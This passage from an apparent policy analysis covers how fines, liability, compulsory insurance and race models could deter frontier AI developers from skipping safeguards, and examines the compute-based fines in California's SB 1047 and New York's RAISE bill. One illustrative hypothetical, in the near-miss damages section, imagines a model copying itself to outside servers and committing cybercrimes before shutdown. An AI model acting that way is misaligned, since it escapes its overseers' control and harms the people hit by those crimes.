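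Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a similar conclusion about combining safety rules with liability, but their argument is based on uncertainty about the law. If companies don't know how much care a court will consider reasonable, negligence liability may lead them to take too little or too much. A safety rule can correct for too little care, and the regulator should make it less strict than if there were no lawsuits. This argument fits AI, where the standard of care is still unsettled.

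A company that obeys the rules should not necessarily still face full liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of litigation discourages companies from entering a market and innovating. If their activity benefits society more than it benefits them, companies that comply with safety standards should face lower penalties or, in some cases, no liability. For AI, the strength of this argument depends on whether the benefits of another model that its developer isn't paid for exceed the harms that its developer doesn't pay for. Full immunity would also remove a high-risk developer's reason to spend more on safety than the rules require.

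### Charging for the near miss

Some harms would be so large that nobody could collect the damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should add punitive damages in smaller cases that show a developer was risking such a harm, even if it wasn't malicious or reckless. Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers and commits a few cybercrimes before someone shuts it down. The victims' losses might be modest, but the developer would also pay for the risk that the episode could have ended far worse.

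Suppose that skipping a $200 million safeguard adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer with $10 billion expects to pay only $10 million of it. Skipping the safeguard also adds a 20% chance of a minor accident that does $100 million of harm, for which the developer expects to pay $20 million (assuming that victims always win). The total of $30 million is far less than the price of the safeguard, so it is too little to deter the developer. Under Weil's approach, if the minor accident happened, the court would divide the $1 billion by the 20% chance of that accident and add the result, $5 billion, as punitive damages. The developer can afford to pay that once. It now expects to pay more than $1 billion if it skips the safeguard, so it installs it.

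The court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In this example, the developer would still install the safeguard even if the court's estimate were only a fifth of the true risk. A more serious problem is that a catastrophe may come with few warnings. If the chance of a minor accident were 1%, the right award would be $100 billion. The developer could pay only a tenth of that, so its expected payment would be about $110 million and it would skip the safeguard.

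American courts would also resist a 50 to 1 ratio of punitive damages to compensation. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A developer that alone knew about a near miss would also have a $5 billion incentive to conceal it, so the proposal needs strong reporting duties and a large discount for companies that report.

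### Making developers insure

Judgment-proof companies, which can't pay for all the harm they might cause, have little reason to buy liability insurance. Shavell observes that if someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium covers losses that he would never have had to pay. A legislature that wants such people or companies to be insured has to require it.

The effect of mandatory liability insurance on AI developers' safety depends on whether insurers can check their safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs less than $500 million, skipping it adds a 5% chance of a $40 billion accident, victims always win, and the law makes a developer with $10 billion insure for the whole amount. An insurer that can check for the safeguard will charge $2 billion more if it is missing, so the developer installs it. An insurer that can't check will charge the same either way, so the developer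 skips it. Without insurance, the developer would have installed the safeguard to avoid a 5% chance of losing its own $10 billion, an expected loss of $500 million, so in this second case the insurance requirement makes it less careful.

Shavell thought insurers could easily verify a safety device but would find it harder to tell how well a utility trained the operators of its nuclear plant. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a developer ran a test but would have more trouble judging whether managers would act on an alarming result. Evidence from other industries is encouraging, at least for the oil and gas drillers that Texas required to be insured.

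A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, so that more of their own money is at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out companies that ought to take part. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. In AI, a high minimum would favor the largest technology companies. Courts could also make parent companies pay, which helps if the parents have money and can control what the developer does. The threat of prison might deter executives who would otherwise let the company go bankrupt, though imprisonment is expensive.

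### The nuclear model

Insurers would not cover early nuclear power plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American operators to carry insurance and backed that insurance with government money. The law directs claims to the operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault, and it caps the total that the industry owes for one accident. Victims depend on Congress for anything above the cap. Since 1975, all operators have had to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. The government has phased out its original guarantee, partly for fear of encouraging carelessness.

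Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only developers would be strictly liable for them, and insurance would be compulsory up to a cap.

Strict and exclusive liability could help even if the amount developers could pay stayed the same, because it would raise victims' chance of winning. In the running example, raising that chance from 25% to 50% doubles what a developer with $10 billion expects to pay, from $125 million to $250 million, so the developer installs the safeguard. But because only the developer would be liable, a company that gives an AI agent access to a power grid would owe nothing if the agent shut the grid down, and would have less reason to be careful.

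Trout argues that a cap well above a developer's assets, backed by insurance, would make the developer pay more than it does now, because bankruptcy already limits what it pays. He also argues that without a cap premiums would be prohibitive, and that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would probably make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. But his 2025 article puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, so someone other than private insurers would have to cover the other $180 billion. Trout envisions the government covering losses that insurers cannot. Unless the government charged careless developers more, its coverage would bring back the problem the scheme is meant to solve. Price-Anderson is a poor precedent for this, since Trout notes that the program charged essentially flat rates.

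American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plant operators' liability to outsiders, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But operators already had this insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. They also had a duty to share one another's losses, which had not led them to police one another. After the accident they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on them to their operators. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself, but it was backed by the government's power to revoke licenses.

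### When insurers make good regulators

Insurers don't reliably make their clients safer. American car insurers pay for a research institute that rates vehicles in crashes, while some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who conceal damaging information. Trout (2025) tries to explain the difference. Insured clients are tempted to be careless because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions outweigh that temptation. For this to happen, clients must be taking too little care to begin with, and the insurer must have the means and a reason to change their behavior.

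Customers already punish companies for many defective products, so Trout expects insurers to improve safety most where rare disasters hurt people other than customers. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. The insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse, but it seems to have reduced catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

Insurers also put more effort into a few large clients than into many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. He expects the best results from specialized insurers, especially mutuals, which their clients own. Limited competition among insurers can also help, because otherwise a rival can undercut an insurer that has paid to make a client safer.

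An insurer can cut its costs by preventing accidents or by helping its clients win in court, and the law affects which it chooses. Clear, strict liability leaves less to argue about. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer that nobody raise the standard.

Insurers also have to anticipate a danger before they can price it. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, according to Trout, but the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. An AI disaster of a kind nobody had imagined would probably catch them unprepared too.

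Trout argues that insurance could do considerable good in frontier AI, but not by default, because ordinary policies exclude or tightly limit catastrophic losses. He blames developers' neglect of such risks on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and rivals' ability to copy safety research. One company's disaster could also ruin the reputation of all. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence doesn't measure how far safety spending falls short. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

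He warns against a broad requirement that many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and learn about other risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have no reason to challenge them. He would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to buy at least $2 billion of cover, for named catastrophes only, from a financially strong outside insurer. Insurers he spoke to would charge perhaps 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

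Even a $2 billion policy is too small for its premium alone to deter a developer from skipping the safeguard. In the running example, skipping it raises the insurer's expected loss by 5% × 25% × $2 billion, or $25 million, and a developer would pay that much more in premiums to save the safeguard's $200 million cost. The insurer would have to make the safeguard a condition of cover. It could do so if the law left the developer no alternative, but it would be demanding a $200 million precaution to reduce its own expected loss by $25 million. A mutual insurer might insist anyway if its members feared that one developer's accident would turn the public and the government against them all. Nuclear operators began to act on that fear only after Three Mile Island.

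## Economic models of AI developers under fines and competition

In the running example, a developer decides whether to fund a $200 million safeguard without considering anyone else. Real developers sell to business customers, who may end up paying part of a penalty, and compete with rivals, who may gain if a developer slows down. Economists have formally modeled both complications, but several of the models don't include fines, so their implications for penalties are indirect.

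### Who ends up paying

Tsoy models a language-model provider that sells access to travel agencies. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over an access fee, adds any safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. In the basic version only the agencies pay for accidents, but an extension makes the provider liable too.

Let P be the highest price any traveler would pay for a booking, w the cost of running the model for one booking, and u the other costs of a booking, including accidents that no amount of training would prevent. Let v be the cost of preventable accidents before any extra training. The total amount of safety training then rises with

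(P − u − w) × v

The first factor, P − u − w, is the room for profit on each booking, and the second, v, is what training can save. Liability for the provider may raise both u, which reduces training, and v, which increases it. Suppose P is $100, u and w total $60, and v is $2, so the product is 40 × 2, or 80. If liability adds $4 of unpreventable accident costs and $1 of preventable ones, the product becomes 36 × 3, or 108, and training increases. If it adds only 10 cents of preventable costs instead of $1, the product is 36 × 2.1, or 75.6, and training falls. Heavy liability for accidents that nobody knows how to prevent can therefore reduce safety work, because it shrinks the business that funds that work.

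The provider can recover some of its liability through the access fee. If the law moves $1 of existing liability per booking from the agencies to the provider, the fee rises by $1, and nobody's profits or safety training change. If the liability is new, Tsoy's equations imply that, with training held fixed, a provider with half the bargaining power passes on half of it. A provider with all the bargaining power passes on none, because it already charges the most the agencies will pay.

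The provider still gains from a safer model. Whether the provider or its customer is liable matters less than it seems to, provided that both can pay damages and victims can sue either. If the customer cannot pay, moving liability to a rich provider creates a cost that nobody bore before. A developer that gives its model away cannot raise an access fee to cover that cost.

Tsoy also considers audits that require a minimum amount of safety training from the provider. Suppose the agencies want a model with 100 units of training, of which the provider supplies 40 and they add 60. If an audit raises the provider's share to 70, the agencies cut theirs to 30, and the final product is no safer. Only a requirement above 100 changes the total. Fines for accidents raise v, so they increase the total directly but lower profits. Subsidies for safety training raise both training and profits, but taxpayers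 fund them.

All of these results on audits assume perfect enforcement, meaning that the regulator has a well-designed audit and fines large enough to guarantee compliance, at a fixed administrative cost. In Tsoy's model, pF therefore already exceeds b, so the model cannot be used to decide how large F should be.

### When compute costs more

A fine set as a share of a developer's computing cost might make compute itself seem more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what a higher price of compute does to safety. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total performance. A disaster cancels the prize and costs every developer something. If X is the compute a developer spends on safety and Y the compute it spends on performance,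 its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

X^α / Y^δ

Here α measures how strongly safety spending improves the odds, and δ how strongly performance spending worsens them, since more capable systems may be harder to make safe. When developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if δ is greater than α. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but its formula and simulations support this version.)

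Suppose the price of compute doubles and developers respond by halving both kinds of spending, measured in compute. With α at 0.5 and δ at 0.75, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%, because slower growth in performance lowers the risk more than the lost safety work raises it. With δ at 0.25, the odds fall by 16%. A government that made compute more expensive without knowing which case applied could therefore make a disaster more likely.

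The paper doesn't model fines, but a fine would effectively raise the cost of compute. A developer that spends C on compute and has a chance p of paying a fine of s times C expects a total cost of C(1 + ps). If the fine is 10% of the compute cost and the chance of paying it is one in four, the fine acts like a 2.5% rise in the price of compute. In the favorable case above, if developers cut their compute in proportion to the price, the fine would raise a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 80% to only about 80.1%.

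This effect arises only if the developer expects the same chance of a fine whatever it does, perhaps because it intends to break the rule anyway or fears a mistaken judgment. A developer that can avoid the fine by complying has a more direct reason to be safe, and almost all of the fine's deterrent value must come from that incentive. If the law counts compute for safety tests as part of compute cost, a developer that tests more faces a larger fine. Counting only training compute would avoid this, but developers would then have reason to relabel some training as testing.

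### Paying the inspectors

Regulators respond to incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which the government licenses private regulators and AI companies must hire one. A regulator chooses whether to pay for good detection tools, and the companies see that choice before deciding whether to develop safely or cut corners. In the main example, a company that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60% risk of disaster. A regulator with good tools catches it 60% of the time, and one without them never does. The penalty is an order to slow down to half the speed of a safe company, rather than a fine.

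In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not keep them motivated. When a regulator has good tools, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops paying for the tools, and the companies go back to neglecting safety. An agency funded by the fines it collects could fall into the same cycle.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying every regulator except those that turn out to have missed unsafe conduct. If k is the extra cost of good tools and d the chance that a poor regulator catches an unsafe company anyway, good tools are worth buying when the payment is greater than

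k / (1 − d²)

When poor regulators catch nothing, the payment need only exceed the cost of the tools. When they catch half of the unsafe companies, the minimum payment is a third higher, because poor regulators more often keep the payment by luck. The threat of losing the payment is real only if the government has its own way to discover what the regulators missed. The paper acknowledges that companies may also prefer to hire lenient regulators.

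Whether the system works depends on how often good regulators catch unsafe companies. In the main example, a detection rate of about 60% comes closest to deterring only the risks that society would want companies to avoid. A much lower rate deters too few companies, and a much higher one also stops some development whose benefits exceed its dangers. As in Becker's theory, a harsher penalty can make up for weaker detection. But Bova and colleagues doubt that a government could shut a powerful company out of the market, and note that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced antitrust action. They also find that excessive deterrence is no longer an important concern once harm to outsiders is large enough, as it may well be for frontier AI.

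### What a head start is worth

Competition raises b, the saving from skipping a precaution. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how strong this pressure might be in a hypothetical race between three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, which makes its models more powerful. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three labs' future earnings. A one-year lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

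On these figures, a one-month lead raises the chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize were worth $100 billion, a lab that skipped a month-long safeguard would gain $1.7 billion on average, even if the safeguard cost nothing. If the lab had a one in four chance of having to pay a fine, the fine would have to exceed $6.7 billion to deter it. A fine that applied to every lab would have to be about as large, because a lab that secretly broke the rule would still get a month ahead of the others. But when every lab complies, none falls behind the others by doing so.

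Gan's main formula gives the reduction in risk that persuades a racing lab to accept one more month of delay:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If three labs (N = 3) discount future profits at 0.25% a month (r), the advantage from a month's lead has a strength (κ) of 0.075, and the prize is half of everything the labs stand to gain (π = 0.5), a racing lab would accept a month of delay only if it lowered the total risk by about 8.3 percentage points (strictly, points of cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over time). If one rule bound all the labs and served their joint interest, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. A racing lab needs a larger reduction because it counts only a third of the risk it adds and hopes to take the prize from the other two. With a fourth lab, the required reduction would rise to 10.6 points.

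The scenario covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

Gan does not model fines, but the formula can be used to estimate how large a charge on speed would have to be to slow three racing labs to the pace of the common rule. Finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% of what a lab stands to gain, mostly because it improves the lab's odds of winning. The charge would have to take away almost all of that, about 2.7% of what the lab stands to gain for each month saved.

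### A penalty on one lab or on all

If only one lab had to pay such a charge, the others would have little reason to follow its lead. Gan compares the effects of one lab cutting its capability research, with its two rivals free to respond, with the effects of all three making the same cut.

| Share of compute left for capability research | Risk of catastrophe if one lab cuts | Risk of catastrophe if all three cut |
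|---|---|---|
| 50% (no cut) | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one lab almost stops its research, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. If the prize were less valuable, the rivals might speed up in response to a small cut by one lab. A penalty that drove a single lab out of the race could therefore reduce risk less than hoped, even if it worked perfectly on that lab.

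What the law penalizes also matters. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs would race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% and leaving less for customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also governed their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, under which six companies voluntarily accepted safety controls and outside audits, to reduce risk without slowing the race. A lab could instead take the extra safety compute from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this can hurt customers less when research already takes most of a lab's compute, but its model does not include rival labs.

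In Gan's model of a race between labs, liability after a catastrophe would add no incentive for safety, because the labs would already have lost everything they stood to gain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also assume that a disaster ends all profits, but they note that firms would slow down more readily if they bore some of society's losses as well. This could apply to a company like Alphabet, which might have other assets left to lose.

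In the model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk if both firms keep pace with safety research, but a disaster becomes possible if either gets ahead of it. Let y be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, z the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and h the rate of disaster during a race.

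- If h is below (1 − g)(y − z), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If h lies between that and (1 − g)y, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If h is above (1 − g)y, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that a firm could gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

With g at 0.5, y at 2 and z at 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If h is 0.9, both firms would earn more at the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. If a penalty on both firms made their own progress less profitable and lowered y to 1.7, the upper threshold would drop to 0.85, and neither firm would race even if it expected the other to. A moderate penalty can therefore have a large effect when h is near a threshold, and almost none when it is far from one.

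Fining only one firm is less promising. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when h is below the upper threshold, the safe pace lasts only if each firm earns more when both keep to it than when both race. A fine on one firm changes that comparison only for that firm, so it helps only if the other firm does not also earn more when both race. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where neither country's courts can reliably fine the other's companies.

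Jensen and colleagues' model suggests an exception when a penalty falls on every developer but one. In it, a large enough discount on compute for a single developer could bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because its rivals could no longer compete and it could take more care. A heavy penalty on all the rivals might have a similar effect. But a small discount sometimes made disaster more likely, and a government that tried this would be choosing which developer wins.

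Firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can't see each other's progress. In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's progress stays hidden until deployment. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats by working at full speed for six months before its rival notices gains a lead equal to three months' work at that speed. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep to the safe pace only if rivals would notice cheating soon enough. This is a reason to penalize developers that conceal what their unreleased models can do, and to let outside evaluators see those models before release.

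### How much the assumptions matter

Gan took the 75% risk and the 18-month race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the value of κ that makes labs race at that speed. The figure of 8.3 therefore comes from the scenario, not from measurements of any lab's behavior. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the figure falls to 1.7, and a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed speed.

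In other cases, whether a policy helps or harms depends on an assumption in the model. Tsoy finds that even weak safety rules do not reduce investment, but reports that they could in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which used a different cost formula and had only one business customer. Tsoy also finds that adding model providers lowers access fees without changing safety investment, whereas Gan finds that more labs generally means more risk. The results differ because the labs in Gan's model compete for a prize that favors whoever finishes first, and Tsoy's providers do not.

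These models show which facts a legislature would need, such as whether a liability rule covers preventable accidents or whether a penalty reaches all the competitors, but they don't provide those facts. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer at many chosen values of α and δ, but they had little evidence of the true values for AI systems. None of the models uses data from a company that was fined, so any estimate of how much developers would respond to a fine has to come from experiments and from industries where penalties have changed.

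## Fines set as a share of computing cost

Legislators have to set the size of a fine without knowing how much each developer would save by skimping on safety or how often inspectors would catch it. In 2024, California's legislators tied the maximum fine to something easier to measure, the cost of the compute used to train the model. The governor vetoed their bill, SB 1047, but New York legislators borrowed the idea a year later. The clause is specific enough to test against the theory.

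### The penalty clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by giving a covered model at least 3 × 10^25 calculations of further training, at a cost above $10 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the compute in the main threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill covered only models that did not yet exist.

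Developers of covered models would have had to secure them against theft, be able to shut them down, and write and follow a safety protocol. They would also have had to assess each model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a weapon, a cyberattack or a model's own criminal conduct.

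The bill would have let the attorney general sue for a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. A developer that spent $1 billion on that compute would have risked a fine of $100 million the first time and $300 million after that. For the smallest model trained from scratch that the bill covered, the first fine could have reached about $10 million. For a model made by further training, the cap on the first fine might have been as low as $1 million if a court counted only the compute its developer had added.

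The bill valued compute at the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid. The maximum fine tripled for later violations, which made it look more like a sanction than a price, in Cooter's terms, since a price doesn't usually rise when an act is repeated.

This fine applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The harm did not have to reach $500 million. But if a developer skipped its annual audit and no such harm or risk resulted, the attorney general could probably have obtained only a court order.

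The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and legal costs. Developers could not shift their liability to users by contract, although they could presumably have recovered some of the cost through higher prices. If affiliated companies had structured themselves to escape liability, and the structure would hinder recovery, a court could hold all of them liable. This would have stopped a rich parent company from avoiding liability by training its models in a subsidiary with no assets.

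Auditors and operators of large computing clusters instead faced fines with fixed dollar limits. The maximum fine started at $50,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

### Amendments and veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. At that stage, the fine was up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30% for later violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). This base was wider than the final one because development costs include things like data as well as compute. Courts could also order a developer to delete a model. The committee describes the requirement of harm or imminent danger as applying to court orders and damages, and lists the fine separately. In the final text, the requirement clearly applied to the fine.

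CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the penalties "excessively harsh", citing both the percentage and the power to delete models. Deletion was arguably much harsher than the fine. A developer that had to retrain a $1 billion model would lose about as much as from a fine of 100% of its compute cost, plus whatever it would have earned in the meantime. The final bill no longer listed deletion, though it still allowed injunctions and any other relief a court considered appropriate.

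In June, Wiener based the fine on the market price of compute instead of the developer's own development cost. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this as a way to "dodge Hollywood Accounting", a reference to film studios arranging their books so that successful films appear to make no profit. A developer that owns its chips can similarly adjust its reported costs by choosing how quickly to write the chips off and which projects to charge for them. Market prices leave some room for argument too. Mowshowitz cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 calculations cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. If the bill had covered that training run at all, a 10% fine could have been $7 million or $11 million.

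The June amendments also added the $100 million threshold, which Mowshowitz thought severely weakened the bill. As compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so increasingly capable models would have been exempt from both the duties and the fine.

The percentages stayed in the bill through the later amendments and votes. The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to a chronology by Maria Bustamante. In August, on industry advice, Wiener removed a penalty for perjury and a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

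Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their cost and the number of calculations in their training instead of by their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of large ones. He agreed that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors" and did not mention the penalty formula, so the veto is little evidence of whether he thought 10% was too high. His doubts about size as a measure of danger still apply to the fine, because it depended on the same measure. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

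### New York and the United Kingdom

In March 2025, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's RAISE bill, which was inspired by California's SB 1047. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), the original bill capped fines at 5% of total compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, half the rates in SB 1047. A later version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

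If the percentages applied to the compute cost of a single model, the change raised the maximum fines for models costing less than $200 million and lowered them for more expensive ones. For a $1 billion model, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million. A further amendment cut the fixed sums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

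A proposal for the United Kingdom, written while the government was drafting its own AI legislation, went much further. It would cap the fine at the entire estimated compute cost of the largest model the company had ever trained, released or not. The regulator would set the fine below that cap according to how far the company had departed from the law, and would be much harsher if something went wrong after the company had ignored a voluntary code.

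The proposal preferred a fine based on the cost of compute to one based on revenue or the quantity of compute. It rejected revenue partly because outsiders can't easily tell how much of the revenue of a company like Google belongs to its AI laboratory. Google's revenue was over $300 billion in 2023, mostly from businesses other than frontier AI. It rejected quantity because the fine might grow too fast as compute became cheaper.

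### Why use compute at all

Training compute is one of a frontier developer's largest expenses, and it is relatively easy to check. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites earlier research by Heim and Koessler that found compute and development cost attractive as regulatory measures because they correlate with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure them early, and outsiders can verify them. A court can't verify the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, or the value of beating a rival to market.

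A fine based on computing cost can be applied to a startup with no revenue or profit, because the startup still has to buy compute. If it has just persuaded investors to fund a $1 billion training run, it can probably find $100 million for a fine, but it could not pay $10 billion in damages. The developer can also work out the largest fine it could face before it decides whether to take a risk.

A fine set as a percentage of computing cost also rises as models become more expensive, so a legislature does not have to keep revising it as it would a fixed sum. A fixed fine of $10 million is 10% of the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.1% of the cost of a $10 billion one.

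To see when a single percentage could work, let C be the compute cost of a model and s the fine as a share of that cost. The fine F is then s times C. A developer complies when the expected penalty is greater than b, its saving from skipping the precaution:

psC > b

Dividing both sides by pC gives the share needed:

s > b/(pC)

If the saving b is a fixed fraction k of the compute cost C, then C cancels out and the condition becomes s > k/p. The same share then deters developers of every size. The figures below are based on an assumed saving of 20% of the compute cost from skipping the safeguard and an assumed one in four chance that the state catches the breach and collects the fine.

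| Compute cost of the model | Saving from skipping the safeguard | The fine must exceed | As a share of compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | 80% |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | 80% |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | 80% |

Some of the savings from skipping safety measures probably grow roughly in proportion to computing cost. Monitoring everything a model produces takes more compute when the model is larger and more heavily used, and delaying a release costs more when more money is tied up in the model.

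Some of what a developer gains by skipping safety work does not grow with its computing cost. If a set of biological weapons tests costs $50 million for any model, the necessary fine is $200 million for every developer, which is 200% of the smallest model's compute cost in the table and 2% of the largest model's. The reward for being first depends on the size of the market, not on a developer's computing cost. By Gan's figures, the fine needed to offset a month's lead in a race for a $100 billion prize is more than $6.7 billion, or about 670% of the cost of a $1 billion model.

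### Was 10% enough?

In the running example, the safeguard costs $200 million and the chance of a fine is one in four. If the model cost $1 billion to train, the fine must exceed 80% of the training cost to deter a developer from skipping the safeguard. Under SB 1047, the expected fine is $25 million for a first violation, at 10% of the training cost, and $75 million for later ones, at 30%. A developer that skipped the safeguard would therefore save an average of $175 million the first time and $125 million each time after that.

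Better enforcement would help, but it couldn't make up for a fine that is too small. Even if the state were certain to catch the breach, the fine would have to be just over 20% to deter it. With a 10% fine, the developer would pay $100 million and still come out $100 million ahead. A 30% fine would work if the state caught more than two in three breaches. The British cap of 100% would deter at the original odds of one in four, because the expected fine would be $250 million, and would still deter as long as the odds stayed above one in five.

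SB 1047's fine would have been more useful against breaches that saved developers less money. If the chance of being fined is one in four, a fine of 10% of the compute cost deters any breach that saves less than 2.5% of that cost, or $25 million for a model with $1 billion in compute costs. That might deter a developer from cutting spending on cybersecurity, but probably not from committing a breach to release its model months earlier.

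These calculations also assume that the state can fine the developer before an accident. Under SB 1047, this would have depended on whether a court regarded the missing safeguard as an imminent risk to public safety. Skipping it adds a 5% chance of a $10 billion accident, which is a serious risk but perhaps not one a judge would call imminent. If the state had to wait for the accident, the chance of a fine would fall from 25% to 1.25% (5% of 25%), and the expected first fine would fall from $25 million to $1.25 million. For the fine alone to deter the developer, it would then have to exceed $16 billion, or 16 times the cost of the model. How courts interpreted "imminent risk" could therefore have mattered far more than whether the fine was set at 10% or 30%.

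On the other hand, the fine would have added to the damages a developer could owe. A developer with $10 billion in assets already expects to pay $125 million in damages if it skips the safeguard. If the state could fine it without waiting for an accident, the first-violation fine would raise its total expected payment to $150 million, and the 30% fine would raise it to about $200 million, almost exactly what the safeguard costs. An injunction could also take away some of the developer's gain by keeping the model off the market until the safeguard was in place.

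The fine would also have depended on how courts counted violations, which the bill left open. Suppose the developer skipped the safeguard, misled the attorney general about its tests and failed to report an incident. A court that counted these as three violations could have fined it 10%, 30% and 30% of the compute cost, or $700 million in all, for an expected fine of $175 million. A court might instead have reserved the 30% rate for developers that broke the law again after a first penalty.

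### Objections to the formula

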